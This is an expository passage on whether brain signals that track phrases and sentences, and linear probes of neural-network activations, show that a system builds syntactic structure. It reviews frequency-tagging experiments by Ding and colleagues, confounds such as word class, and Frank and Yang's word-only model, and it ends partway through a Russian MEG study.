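# When a signal that tracks a structure does not show that the system builds it: brain recordings and neural-network probes

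## The inference and the tools behind it

Neural tracking is brain activity that keeps time with something in a stimulus or in the listener's interpretation of it. When people listen to speech, some of this activity follows phrases and sentences, and it can do so even when nothing audible marks where one phrase ends and the next begins. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Nai Ding and colleagues, published in 2016. One can argue from such results that the brain must have built the phrases, because the signal follows them and they are not in the sound. *Characterizing Neural Entrainment to Hierarchical Linguistic Units using Electroencephalography (EEG)* (Ding, Melloni and colleagues, 2017) describes cortical rhythms that track "internally constructed linguistic units". Researchers who study artificial neural networks sometimes reason similarly. They train a small model to predict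 a sentence's grammatical structure from a network's internal numbers, and if it succeeds, they are tempted to say that the network parses sentences.

This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of alternatives. The absence of an audible boundary removes one rival source of the signal and leaves any others where they were. The conclusion also tends to run together four claims that need different evidence:

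- (a) The signal covaries with the structure.
- (b) The structure is decodable from the signal, meaning that an outside observer could recover it.
- (c) The system built the structure: it computed the structure from inputs that do not already carry it in an equally accessible form.
- (d) The system uses the structure, so that a change to it would change what the system goes on to do.

In *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, Martin and Doumas (2017) ask whether the cortical signal reflects "mere" tracking of linguistic structure or the generation of that structure as speech comes in.

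The condition on inputs in (c) matters because, for anyone who knows English, a row of words usually determines how they group, so in one sense the information is already in the input. The achievement at issue is making that grouping explicit when working it out from the words requires a grammar.

A sound-level meter in a school corridor shows that a signal can covary with a structure, and the structure can be decoded from it, without the system building that structure. The readings jump every fifty minutes, jump higher at lunch and stay flat overnight, so a stranger with a few weeks of them could reconstruct most of the timetable. The meter doesn't build the timetable, because the noise reaching it already follows one. Switching off the bells wouldn't change the readings much, since several hundred pupils would still leave their classrooms at the same times. An investigator who had considered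 only the bells as an outside source of the pattern would then wrongly conclude that the meter generated the timetable itself.

Building and use can also come apart. A listener may rely on a grouping that the speaker's pauses supplied, which is use without much building, and a network could in principle compute a structure that none of its later stages ever draws on. (Philosophers add further conditions before they call a state a representation.)

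### Phrases and prosody

Phrase structure is the grouping of words into phrases, and of phrases into larger phrases and sentences. Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, give the example *dry fur rubs skin*. The adjective and the first noun make a noun phrase (NP), the verb and the second noun make a verb phrase (VP), and the two phrases together make the sentence (S):

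```
             S
          /     \
        NP       VP
       /  \     /  \
     Adj   N   V    N
     dry  fur rubs skin
```

Linguists defend such groupings with tests. *It* can replace *dry fur* (*it rubs skin*), and *does* can replace *rubs skin* (*dry fur rubs skin and wet fur does too*), but no single word can replace *fur rubs*. Word order alone does not mark this difference, since *fur* and *rubs* are adjacent just as *dry* and *fur* are. A signal that follows the tree therefore seems to need a special explanation.

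In ordinary speech, prosody (melody, stress, timing and pauses) helps listeners find where phrases end. *Syntactic and Prosodic Phrasal Alignment in Naturalistic Language* (Bannon, Hlachova and Ferreira, 2026) explains that speakers typically lengthen the last word of a phrase and often pause after it, and that in English a falling pitch can mark the same spot. In an example from *On the representation of hierarchical structure*, *when Roger left the house became irrelevant* has one meaning with a pause after *left* and another with a pause after *house*. A device that only detects silences could find the boundary from such a pause. So a brain signal that follows phrases in natural speech may simply follow the sound.

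Prosodic and syntactic grouping do not always agree. Bannon and colleagues describe one family of theories in which a speaker saying *The old musician played the violin in the crowded cafe* puts a prosodic break after *played*, even though the syntax groups *played* with *the violin*. A speaker who is out of breath will also break the sentence into shorter prosodic phrases without changing its grammar. Experimenters can use these mismatches to tell the two groupings apart in a recording, which they could not do if the groupings always coincided.

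### From a repeating response to a peak

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors just outside the head to measure the very weak magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce. Intracranial recording uses electrodes that surgeons have implanted inside the skull for clinical reasons.

EEG and MEG follow events closely in time, but they are noisy. Dimmock, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian analysis of phase data in EEG and MEG* that blinks and daydreaming both affect the recordings. One way to reduce the effect of this noise is frequency tagging. The experimenter presents each kind of unit at its own fixed rate and looks for a response at that rate, so noise at other frequencies matters much less. Vision researchers do this by varying the brightness of an image at a fixed frequency, as Arora, Hustá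 and colleagues (2026) describe in *A collaborative guide to Rapid Invisible Frequency Tagging (RIFT)*. With language, the words might come at four a second, or 4 Hz. If every two words form a phrase and every four a sentence, the phrase rate is 2 Hz and the sentence rate 1 Hz. The flicker is physically present in the light, but the loudness of evenly timed words without prosody has no 2 Hz rhythm, so a 2 Hz response looks like good evidence of grouping.

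To find the response, researchers apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a recording as a sum of sine waves. For trial *k* and frequency *f*, it yields a complex number *X*ₖ(*f*). The magnitude of this number is the strength of the wave, and its angle θₖ(*f*), the phase, is the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. A response that repeats exactly every *T* seconds can have power only at the fundamental frequency *f*₀ = 1/*T* and at whole multiples of it, the harmonics. Noise spreads over the whole spectrum, so the repeating response can stand out as a narrow peak. A recording of *D* seconds gives frequency steps of 1/*D*, so longer recordings separate neighbouring frequencies better. The 14.08-second trials that Ding and colleagues analysed give steps of 0.071 Hz.

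Zhou, Melloni and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretations of Frequency Domain Analyses of Neural Entrainment*, use artificial signals to show that these spectra need careful reading. Only a pure sine wave has all its power at *f*₀. A wave that lasts 200 milliseconds and recurs once a second has power at 1 Hz and at a range of harmonics, with the most at 4 Hz. A peak at the phrase rate of 2 Hz could therefore be a by-product of a response to whole sentences at 1 Hz. A claim about phrases is safer if the peak remains when the stream has phrases but no sentences. A missing peak can also mislead. If the amplitude of a 20 Hz oscillation rises and falls once a second, the signal has an obvious 1 Hz rhythm, but its spectrum has power at 19, 20 and 21 Hz and none at 1 Hz.

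Researchers then need to know whether the response holds the same timing from trial to trial. Evoked power measures the part that does. For *K* trials, Ding and colleagues compute it as

*E*(*f*) = |Σₖ *X*ₖ(*f*)|² / *K*

Evoked power is calculated by summing the trials before squaring, so waves with the same phase in every trial add up and waves with random phases mostly cancel. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the power spectrum of the average of all the trials. Induced power measures the variation of each trial around that average. The separation is imperfect because averaging does not always remove everything that is out of phase, as *Sequential temporal anticipation characterized by neural power modulation* notes about the term "evoked power".

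Inter-trial phase coherence ignores strength altogether:

*R*(*f*) = |Σₖ exp(*i*θₖ(*f*))| / *K*

Each trial is represented by an arrow of length one that points in the direction of its phase, and *R* is the length of the average arrow. If all the phases agree, *R* is 1. Four trials with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees give 0, and two trials at 0 degrees with two at 90 give about 0.71. One trial with a very large response can dominate evoked power, but every trial has equal weight in *R*. With a finite number of trials, random phases usually give an *R* above zero (near 0.2 is typical for 24 trials), so researchers compare a peak with other frequencies or with a control stimulus.

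Both measures discard the average phase, so a peak at 2 Hz is evidence that something recurs with every second word, but it does not show which words the listener grouped together. Suppose a listener grouped the stream wrongly and heard *fur rubs* as a unit, then the next two words, and so on. Those groups would also recur at 2 Hz, and the peak could be just as high. In principle the phase might distinguish the right grouping from the wrong one, but Dimmock and colleagues describe the average phase as too variable across participants and electrodes to be very informative.

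It also does not show how the brain produces the rhythm. Many researchers call the phenomenon "entrainment", which usually implies that ongoing brain oscillations synchronize with the stimulus. But a separate response to each phrase could also produce peaks. Beier, Chantavarin and colleagues, in *Cortical Tracking of Speech*, prefer "tracking" because it does not assume a particular mechanism.

### Activations and the linear probe

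An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. A language model, a network that learns to predict words, first turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer combines the vectors from the layer before, using weights set during training, and passes on new ones. In most current language models, a layer also mixes information between positions, so the vector at *skin* can depend on *dry*, *fur* and *rubs*. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes them as *f*ₗ(*x*), for input *x* and layer *l*.

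A probe is a second, much smaller model that takes the activations and predicts some property *z*, such as a word's class or its depth in the syntax tree. The researcher leaves the network as it is, runs sentences with known labels through it, trains the probe on some of the resulting activations and tests it on others. A linear probe can do nothing beyond a weighted sum:

*ẑ* = *W h* + *b*, where *h* = *f*ₗ(*x*)

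Training the probe sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. *W* has one row if the probe predicts a number, such as depth, and one row per category if it predicts a category. For categories, the probe's prediction is the one with the highest score. With 1,000 activations and ten word classes, the probe has 10,010 adjustable numbers.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might learn the grammar itself from activations that record little more than the words. A linear probe is less able to do this, so its success suggests that the property is fairly explicit in the activations. This shows decodability in a stronger sense than a spectral peak does, because the probe must give an answer for each word. But the network and the probe are trained separately, and as Belinkov stresses, a good probe score does not settle whether the network uses the property to produce its own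 output.

### Cues that go along with the structure

In *dry fur rubs skin*, the only nouns are the last words of the two phrases, so a long stream of such sentences has a noun at every second word. A brain that responded slightly more to nouns than to other words, and did no grouping at all, would produce a 2 Hz rhythm with the same timing in every trial. Both evoked power and phase coherence could then show a peak at the phrase rate. Similarly, a probe trained on these sentences to pick out the last word of each phrase could score perfectly on activations that encode word class and nothing about phrases.

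Being a noun is in this case a confounding cue, a third variable that covaries with the structure and could produce the signal by itself. The algebra is short. Let *S* stand for the structure, *C* for the cue and *R* for the measured signal, and suppose that *R* = *aC* + noise, where the noise has nothing to do with *S*. Then

Cov(*R*, *S*) = *a* · Cov(*C*, *S*)

The structure plays no part in producing *R*, but *R* covaries with it whenever the cue does. Adding more trials, or more sentences for the probe, reduces the noise but leaves Cov(*C*, *S*) unchanged, so the misleading result only becomes more statistically significant. I think frequency tagging is especially vulnerable to this problem because it depends on strictly repeating stimuli, so any property tied to a word's position repeats as regularly as the phrases do.

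Researchers can better distinguish a cue from the structure by using material in which the two do not coincide. Psycholinguists routinely compare sentences that are matched on properties such as word frequency and predictability and differ only in the property under study. Beier and colleagues recommend this practice to researchers who record neural tracking. Grammar makes the matching hard because phrases consist of word classes, so changing one tends to change the other. With an artificial network, researchers can also alter the activations directly and measure the effect on the output. They have no comparably precise way to edit the brain activity of a person who is listening to a sentence.

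## The experiment that removed the sound cues

Since nobody can edit the phrases inside a listener's head, Ding, Melloni and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical Tracking of Hierarchical Linguistic Structures in Connected Speech*, edited the speech instead. They made streams of syllables with no audible sign of where a phrase ends, changed the linguistic structure from one stream to the next, and recorded from listeners' brains with MEG. (The paper went online in December 2015. Its usual date of 2016 is that of the printed journal.)

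### Forty syllables in ten seconds

In ordinary speech, people start forming the next sound before finishing the current one, so each syllable carries traces of its neighbours. Phoneticians call this coarticulation, and like pauses, lengthening and pitch, it could help a listener work out which syllables belong together. Ding and colleagues removed all these cues by having a speech synthesizer produce every syllable separately. Each Mandarin syllable lasted 250 milliseconds and the next followed without a gap. A trial contained ten four-syllable sentences and lasted ten seconds.

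One of the sentences was *lǎoniú gēngdì*, roughly "old cattle plough the field". It has a two-syllable subject and a two-syllable predicate, and all fifty sentences in its set divide in the same place. In a continuous stream of these sentences with syllables at 4 Hz, the two-syllable units occur at 2 Hz and the sentences at 1 Hz.

The researchers also computed the spectrum of the sound's envelope, which is the rise and fall of its loudness over time, and found a peak at 4 Hz but none at 2 Hz or 1 Hz. The MEG spectrum of eight native Mandarin speakers had peaks at all three frequencies.

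But loudness is only one property of sound. If the syllables in first position happened to have a higher average pitch than the others, the pitch would rise once a second, yet the loudness envelope could still show no peak at 1 Hz. The researchers needed a way to keep all such chance patterns in the recordings and remove only the sentences.

### Taking the structure away

The experimenters shuffled syllables between sentences but kept each one's position, so a third syllable in one sentence became the third syllable in another. Any acoustic feature specific to third syllables still recurred once a second, but the syllables no longer formed words or sentences. Only the 4 Hz peak remained. The Mandarin speakers were still listening for sentences, because their task in this condition was to detect an occasional correct one.

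The table shows the results for this stream and the other fixed-rate streams that Ding and colleagues presented, each to eight listeners.

| Stream | Listeners | Peaks at the rates of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin sentences, two syllables + two | Mandarin speakers | 1, 2 and 4 Hz |
| The same syllables, shuffled | Mandarin speakers | 4 Hz only |
| Two-syllable phrases with no sentences | Mandarin speakers | 2 and 4 Hz |
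| One-syllable verb + three-syllable noun phrase | Mandarin speakers | 1 and 4 Hz, none at 2 Hz |
| Mandarin sentences, two + two | English speakers who know no Chinese | 4 Hz only |
| English sentences, two words + two | English speakers | Sentence, phrase and syllable rates |

The shuffled stream also provides evidence that the 2 Hz and 1 Hz peaks are not by-products of the brain's own dynamics. A system driven at one rate sometimes responds at half that rate for physical reasons. For example, a person pumping a swing stands and squats twice for each full cycle of the swing. If the peaks arose this way, any 4 Hz stream of syllables should have produced them, but the shuffled stream did not. Later work supports the same conclusion. *The Neural Correlates of Linguistic Structure Building* (Ding, 2022), a reply to two critics, cites a study in which Sheng and colleagues presented the same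 phrases at either 1 Hz or 2 Hz. The response followed the phrases at both rates and involved similar cortical networks.

The English speakers who knew no Chinese provide a different kind of control, because they heard the same recordings as the Mandarin speakers. The two slower peaks must therefore depend on something the Mandarin speakers knew. In a supplementary comparison across several streams, the Mandarin speakers had a stronger 1 Hz response when the stream contained four-syllable units and a stronger 2 Hz response when it contained two-syllable phrases. The English speakers' responses at those rates did not differ reliably between streams. Both groups had a 4 Hz response throughout, though it was weaker when the researchers played the syllables backwards.

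Ding and colleagues made the phrase-only stream by stringing together the two-syllable verbs and verb phrases from the sentences. The 1 Hz peak disappeared and the 2 Hz peak stayed. So, at least in this stream, the 2 Hz peak can't be a harmonic of a response to sentences.

The one-plus-three stream tests whether listeners simply hear syllables in pairs, as people do with the ticking of a clock. In *zhēng guàntāngbāo*, "braising the soup dumplings", for example, a one-syllable verb precedes a three-syllable noun. A unit still ends every four syllables, but nothing recurs every two. Hearing the syllables in pairs would still have produced a 2 Hz peak, but Ding and colleagues found none.

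A toy calculation makes the prediction clearer. Suppose that the brain gives a brief response of size *a* at the end of the first group and one of size *b* at the end of the second, and that this repeats every second. In the two-plus-two stream these responses are half a second apart. In the one-plus-three stream the end of one unit comes a quarter of a second before the end of the next verb. Apart from a factor for the shape of a single response, the amplitudes are:

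- Two plus two: |*a* − *b*| at 1 Hz and *a* + *b* at 2 Hz.
- One plus three: √(*a*² + *b*²) at 1 Hz and |*a* − *b*| at 2 Hz.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the 2 Hz component vanishes under the one-plus-three division, as it did in the experiment. But the 1 Hz component then vanishes under the two-plus-two division, where Ding and colleagues did find a peak. So an identical signal at the end of every phrase is not enough to explain the sentence-rate peak. The brain must respond differently to the two halves of the sentence, which it may do because the second half completes a sentence or because the first half contains a noun and the second a verb.

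Many of the two-syllable units in the Mandarin sentences are single words, and recognizing a two-syllable word is closer to looking it up than to building a phrase. The Mandarin 2 Hz peak could therefore reflect either words or phrases. The English streams avoid this ambiguity because Ding and colleagues made all sixty English sentences from one-syllable words, so any two-syllable unit must be two words. They presented the English slightly more slowly, which put the three peaks a little below 4, 2 and 1 Hz.

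### Keeping the probabilities level

Words usually become easier to predict as a sentence unfolds, then harder again when the next sentence begins. A brain that tracked only how predictable each word was from the word before could therefore show a rhythm at the sentence rate. Ding and colleagues tested this possibility with two sets of English sentences, again with eight listeners. The transitional probability between words was high within sentences and low across sentence boundaries in one set, and the same everywhere in the other.

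If the brain followed only transitional probability, the second set should have produced no sentence-rate peak. Both sets produced one, and the researchers could not distinguish the two responses. They also found peaks at twice the sentence rate in both sets, but these could simply be harmonics of the sentence-rate response.

This control made the probabilities equal within the experiment, but the listeners had heard English all their lives and already knew its probabilities. So the researchers invented a language, which *Rule-based and word-level statistics-based processing of language* (Ding, Melloni and colleagues, 2016) describes. Each "sentence" has three slots, and each slot is filled by a random draw from its own three candidate syllables, independently of the other slots. Whatever syllable a listener has just heard, each candidate for the next slot has a probability of 1/3, both within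 a sentence and from one sentence to the next. Syllables came every 0.3 seconds, so the syllable rate was 3.3 Hz and the sentence rate was 1.1 Hz.

Five people learned five such languages. In the first session they listened without being taught the grammar, and the MEG response peaked only at the syllable rate. In the second session the researchers explained the three-slot structure, had the listeners memorize which syllables belonged in which slot, and played them training sentences separated by 300-millisecond gaps. The listeners then heard the original gapless streams again and had to report the grammar afterwards. This time a peak appeared at 1.1 Hz.

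The sample was small, but each of the five listeners served as their own control and heard the same recordings before and after learning the three slots. The sound and the transitional probabilities therefore did not change. Knowing the slots was enough to produce a sentence-rate response to syllables that formed no meaningful expression in any language.

### Uneven sentences and recordings from inside the skull

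All of these streams are strictly regular, which real speech never is. Ding and colleagues therefore also mixed Mandarin sentences of four to eight syllables in one stream, again with no gap between them. Frequency tagging doesn't work on such a stream because the sentences have no fixed rate, so the researchers averaged the response to sentences of the same length and tracked it over time. Activity rose after a sentence boundary and declined over the last syllables of the sentence.

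This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' point that a strong 1 Hz peak implies a slow change that lasts for much of the cycle. Brief responses repeated at such a low rate contribute little power at that rate.

The researchers then tested whether a decoder could identify a sentence's length from the brain's response to it. The decoder compared each response with the average time course for each length and chose correctly for 34.9% of sentences. Guessing among the five equally common lengths would give 20%, so single responses contain some information about sentence length. In a further test, the grammatical subject of each sentence was either three or four syllables long. The response rose again when the predicate began, which was earlier after the shorter subjects.

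MEG cannot easily locate these responses in the brain. Ding and colleagues located them more precisely in five patients who had electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Phrase-rate and sentence-rate responses came from the left inferior frontal gyrus and, in both hemispheres, from the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the upper side of the temporal lobe. The sites that responded to phrases overlapped only partly with those that responded to sentences. This weighs against the idea that both peaks come from one source whose waveform has a harmonic at 2 Hz.

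A much larger set of recordings now supports the basic pattern. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, played similar Mandarin streams to 20 patients with epilepsy and analysed 1,743 recording contacts, many of them deep in the brain. With shuffled syllables, 28.8% of contacts responded at 4 Hz but fewer than 1% did at 2 Hz or 1 Hz. With phrases, 8.2% responded at 2 Hz and 0.17% at 1 Hz. With sentences, 9.9% responded at 2 Hz and 7.2% at 1 Hz. These percentages depend on where surgeons placed the electrodes, so they don't measure how much of the brain takes part. The changes between conditions are more informative, and they follow the linguistic structure closely.

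### The argument in six premises

To get from these results to a brain that builds syntactic structure, one needs something like the following:

1. The brain's response peaks at the phrase rate and the sentence rate.
2. No sound recurs at those rates.
3. No property of single words or word pairs that the brain could follow without grouping recurs at those rates.
4. So listeners group the words into phrases and sentences.
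5. The grouping follows syntax, and not meaning or a prosody that listeners imagine.
6. The peak reflects the grouping operation itself.

The fourth step is inferred from the first three by elimination. The last two are further claims about what kind of grouping it is and how the signal relates to it. Someone could accept the first four steps and reject either of the last two.

The evidence that the peaks exist is strong. They appear in two languages and in recordings from inside the skull. Frank and Yang, who dispute the interpretation, also found them when they reanalysed the MEG data.

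The evidence that no sound produces these brain signals is also very good, because any weaknesses in the controls are different ones. The flat envelope rules out a rhythm in loudness. The shuffled stream controls for other acoustic differences between positions in the sentence. Testing listeners who knew no Chinese controls for anything in the recordings that a brain could follow without knowing the language, and the artificial grammar repeats this control within the same listeners. Together, these results exclude many explanations in which the brain merely reacts to a pause, a long final syllable, a drop in pitch or the join between two syllables.

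The experiment without sound cues shows that the brain can produce phrase-rate activity without audible prosody. It doesn't show that prosody contributes nothing when it is present, or that grammar is the only remaining explanation. *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking* describes the phrases and sentences in these streams as tagged "only by virtue of participants' knowledge of grammar". But a Mandarin speaker also knows what the words mean and which of them are nouns, while an English speaker who has never learned Chinese knows neither.

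Ding and colleagues thoroughly tested one word-level property, the transitional probability between neighbours, and showed that the sentence-rate peak does not need it. But they did not separate grouping from word class, which is the trouble with the third premise. In each stream that lost a peak, the change that removed a level of grouping also removed a regularity among the words. Shuffling destroyed the words as well as the sentences. The phrase-only stream removed the subject nouns along with the sentences, so nouns and verbs no longer alternated once a second. In the one-plus-three stream, the verb comes every fourth syllable, so a brain that reacted to verbs would also give a peak at 1 Hz.

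The artificial grammar is still partly open to this objection. Its listeners had to memorize which syllables belonged in the first slot, and a slightly larger response to those syllables would then recur at 1.1 Hz even if listeners never combined three syllables into a unit. The sentences of uneven length are less open to it because no word class recurs in them at a fixed interval. But subjects still tend to come before verbs, so the response could track the order of word classes. Frank and Yang obtained spectra much like the human ones from a model that represents single words and never combines them. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, call this situation an "inferential impasse".

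If the third premise is open, the peaks don't establish the fourth. They may not be evidence that listeners group the words, though hardly anyone would conclude that listeners leave them ungrouped. A person who understands *dry fur rubs skin* knows that the fur is dry and the skin is not, so they must have related the right words to each other somehow.

### Syntax alone?

Ding and colleagues are inconsistent about what the grouping is based on. They introduce their materials by saying that listeners could extract the structure only with lexical, syntactic and semantic knowledge, but later say that listeners build it using syntax alone. The first statement accurately describes what the stimuli leave available once the prosody is gone. Supporting the second would require an experiment that removes meaning and keeps syntax, and the paper doesn't contain one for a natural language. In *dry fur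 rubs skin*, the noun phrase *dry fur* also describes a single thing, and the verb phrase *rubs skin* also describes a single action.

Perhaps "alone" is meant to exclude only prosody and probability, the rival explanations that the experiments address. That reading removes the contradiction, but it also removes any claim about meaning. The Max Planck Society's public announcement, *We do have a grammar in our head* (2015), went well beyond that reading. It reported that people can comprehend hierarchical structure even in a meaningless sentence, and it quoted David Poeppel, one of the experimenters, as concluding that "we must use the grammar in our head". Yet its examples of less predictable sentences include *Pink toys hurt girls*, which is odd but meaningful.

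The artificial grammar lacks meaning, but it also has very little syntax. Its only rule is that the three slots come in a fixed order, and none of its sentences contains a phrase. The experiment therefore shows that people can produce a sentence-rate response by applying a rule they have just been taught, which is far from showing that English or Mandarin speakers group words by syntax and ignore what the words mean.

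In their later review, Ding and colleagues cite an experiment by Nozaradan and colleagues (2011), who played people evenly timed tones and asked them to imagine a beat on every second or every third tone. EEG peaks appeared at the rate of the imagined beat, but not when the same people heard the tones as an even series. Ding and colleagues take this as support for their view, because the grouping comes from a rule in the listener's head, not from the input. But the tones have no syntax. If imagining a beat is enough to produce a peak, listeners who silently give each phrase a melody or a stress could produce one too. *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses previously attributed to grammatical processing* argues that such prosody contributes to these responses. The one-plus-three stream rules out a fixed habit of hearing syllables in pairs, but not an imagined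 rhythm that adapts to the phrases.

### The peak and the operation

None of the controls directly tests the sixth premise. They all vary whether there is a structure for the listener to find, and a peak that appears only when the structure is present could arise at any point after the listener has found it. For example, the brain might respond when it finishes a phrase and discards it from working memory, or when it works out what the phrase means. Either response would recur at the phrase rate and vanish for shuffled syllables. Kazanina and Tavano, critics to whom Ding replied in 2022, suggest that the rhythm may be "a byproduct of the existence of hierarchical units in language". The intracranial recordings show where the responses occur, and that phrases and sentences engage partly different sites, but a site that holds a finished phrase would look much the same in these data as one that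 assembles it.

In that reply, Ding states the original study's hypothesis modestly, saying that neural activity can track each linguistic structure that a listener mentally constructs. By "tracking" he means that the waveform has features that match the structure's duration, so a by-product could satisfy the definition. He also advises researchers to focus less on whether the response is an oscillation or a series of evoked responses, and more on which processing steps could generate it and how syntactic complexity, prosody and meaning each affect it.

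## Word classes and probabilities that repeat at the phrase rate

In the English sentences used in 2016, nouns recur at the phrase rate and verbs at the sentence rate. This contradicts the third premise, that nothing about single words or neighbouring pairs recurs at either rate. Frank and Yang used their word-only model to work out how much of the brain's response such regularities could explain.

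### A model with words and no phrases

The model starts with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A small network called Skipgram learns them from raw text by predicting the five words on either side of each word. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so *fur* and *skin* are close together, *rat* is a little further away, and *rubs* is far from all three. The text doesn't label which words are nouns, but nouns occur in similar enough surroundings for their vectors to resemble one another. Frank and Yang trained twelve sets of vectors in each language, with about 300 numbers per word, and treated each set as one simulated participant.

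Four steps lead from the vectors to a spectrum:

1. Replace each word in the stream with its vector *v*, which lasts for the 250 milliseconds of the word.
2. Delay the start. Until a random moment τ, between 15 and 65 milliseconds into the word, the signal is only noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to each of the 300 or so dimensions separately, as if each were a sensor on the scalp.
4. Average the power over the dimensions and look for frequencies that stand out from their neighbours.

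The signal in dimension *i* is therefore

*w*ᵢ(*t*) = εᵢ(*t*) for *t* < τ, and *v*ᵢ + εᵢ(*t*) for *t* ≥ τ

where ε is random noise. The delay matters more than it seems to, because the short gap at the start of every word produces the peak at the word rate. If each vector followed the last without a gap, the 4 Hz component would cancel out. The peaks at 1 Hz and 2 Hz come from the vectors themselves.

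The model has an extra step for Mandarin, because many Mandarin words have two or more syllables and a listener hears the first syllable before knowing which word is coming. At each syllable, the model uses a weighted average of the vectors of all words that begin with the syllables so far, and it starts again when no word fits. It therefore assembles syllables into words in Mandarin, but nothing larger. In the English streams it assembles nothing, because every word has one syllable.

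Frank and Yang chose the model's three adjustable numbers (the average delay, its spread and the amount of noise) by eye, to make the English spectrum resemble the human one. The peaks did not depend on this particular choice, because they appeared with most of the combinations the researchers tried. The spectrum went flat only when the noise was very high or when much of the word information arrived too late to count. The same values also worked for Mandarin.

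For both the English sentences and the two-plus-two Mandarin sentences, the model gives peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. For phrases without sentences it gives peaks at 2 and 4 Hz, as in the human data. It departs slightly from the human results in the remaining two conditions:

- With shuffled syllables, the model keeps a very small 1 Hz peak that the human listeners did not show. Each syllable had kept its position in the sentence, so a trace of the old regularity remained. Frank and Yang suggest that people may stop guessing at words when they hear mostly nonsense, while the model carries on.
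- With one-plus-three sentences, the model's 2 Hz peak shrinks but stays significant. The human spectrum also has a small bump there, which is not significant.

Neither departure is a strong objection. Simulated participants differ from one another far less than people do, so an effect too small to detect in eight human listeners can be highly significant in the model.

Word class alone is nearly enough to produce the peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. The peaks remained when Frank and Yang replaced each English word with a label for its most frequent class, using 13 labels whose vectors had nothing in common. They assigned the labels without considering the sentence, so *fat* in *fat rat sensed fear* had the same label as it would anywhere else.

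The model loosely reproduces two other results that Ding and colleagues took as evidence of structure. The first was that brain activity fell around phrase and sentence boundaries. The length of the model's vectors drops there too, because a new word usually begins at a boundary, and the model's average over all the words that share a first syllable tends to be a short vector. The second was that phrases and sentences engaged partly different places in the cortex. Among the model's dimensions that had a phrase or sentence rhythm but no word rhythm, those with a strong 1 Hz peak tended to have a weak 2 Hz peak (*r* = −0.43). This is only an analogy, since a dimension of a word vector is not a place in the brain, but it makes the separate locations weaker evidence for separate levels of structure.

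### The same peaks by hand

A small calculation shows why a model without phrases can do this. Suppose that the response to four successive words has the sizes *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄, and that the pattern repeats every second. Leaving out a factor for the shape of each response, the power is:

- at 1 Hz: (*x*₁ − *x*₃)² + (*x*₂ − *x*₄)²
- at 2 Hz: (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄)²

The 1 Hz power depends on differences between words two places apart, and the 2 Hz power depends on the difference between the odd-numbered and even-numbered words. For the sequence adjective, noun, verb, noun, several ways of responding to the words give the following results.

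| Response to each word | dry | fur | rubs | skin | Power at 1 Hz | Power at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a noun | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 for a verb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of phrases completed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 for a noun, 1 for a verb | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Surprise: 2 at the start of a sentence, 1 at the start of its second phrase | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

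A response to nouns gives power at 2 Hz and none at 1 Hz. A response to verbs gives power at both rates, because a brief event that repeats once a second also has harmonics, including one at 2 Hz. In the row that counts phrases, *fur* completes the noun phrase, and *skin* completes both the verb phrase and the whole sentence. This pattern also gives power at 1 Hz and 2 Hz, so grouping and word class predict peaks at the same frequencies.

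The heights of the peaks don't distinguish these explanations either. A brain that responded twice as strongly to nouns as to verbs, and not at all to adjectives, would produce peaks with exactly the same power as the phrase count does. Even the shape of the response over time may not distinguish them. The surprise row is the phrase row shifted one word later, and subtracting each value in the surprise row from 2 gives the row for nouns and verbs. Researchers rarely know in advance how long the brain's response is delayed or whether it will be positive or negative at a given electrode, so they could easily mistake any of these patterns for another.

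The calculation also suggests a comparison that might distinguish a response to word class from a response to sentences. If adjectives, nouns and verbs evoke average responses of *a*, *n* and *v*, the 1 Hz power is (*a* − *v*)². The nouns cancel out, provided that subjects and objects evoke the same average response. If every noun is replaced with a random word of another class, which destroys the sentences, a response to word class should therefore still produce a 1 Hz peak, but a response to sentences should not. Frank and Yang proposed this "word salad" test, and their model keeps its 1 Hz peak when only the adjectives and verbs stay in place.

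They don't claim that the brain never builds phrases, and they note that the hierarchical model of Martin and Doumas predicts similar spectra for English. They argue that the word account is simpler, because listeners have to know what kinds of words they are hearing before they can group them, so an account with phrases needs everything in the word account plus the grouping. But listeners have to combine words for other reasons. As *Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building* points out, people understand combinations of words they have never met before. If the brain relates words to each other anyway, leaving that step out of the explanation doesn't make the overall account simpler, which weakens their argument. Whether these particular peaks depend on that step still needs to be tested.

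### One vowel in Russian

Kalenkovich, Shestakova and Kazanina (2022), in *Frequency tagging of syntactic structure or lexical properties; a registered MEG study*, changed how the words group and left the words almost untouched. Russian makes this possible because a noun's ending marks its role in the sentence:

- *Povar Diny pechot bliny*, "Dina's cook is making pancakes", has a two-word subject and a two-word verb phrase.
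- *Povar Dine pechot bliny*, "the cook is making pancakes for Dina", has a one-word subject and a three-word verb phrase.

The researchers made sixty such pairs from two-syllable words. Each syllable lasted 320 milliseconds, so two-word units came at 0.78 Hz and sentences at 0.39 Hz. If the brain tracks phrases, the 0.78 Hz peak should be larger for *Dina's cook*. The researchers first ran Frank and Yang's model on the sentences, and it did not predict a larger peak. The study was a registered report, so journal reviewers assessed the hypotheses and the analysis before the researchers had the full results.

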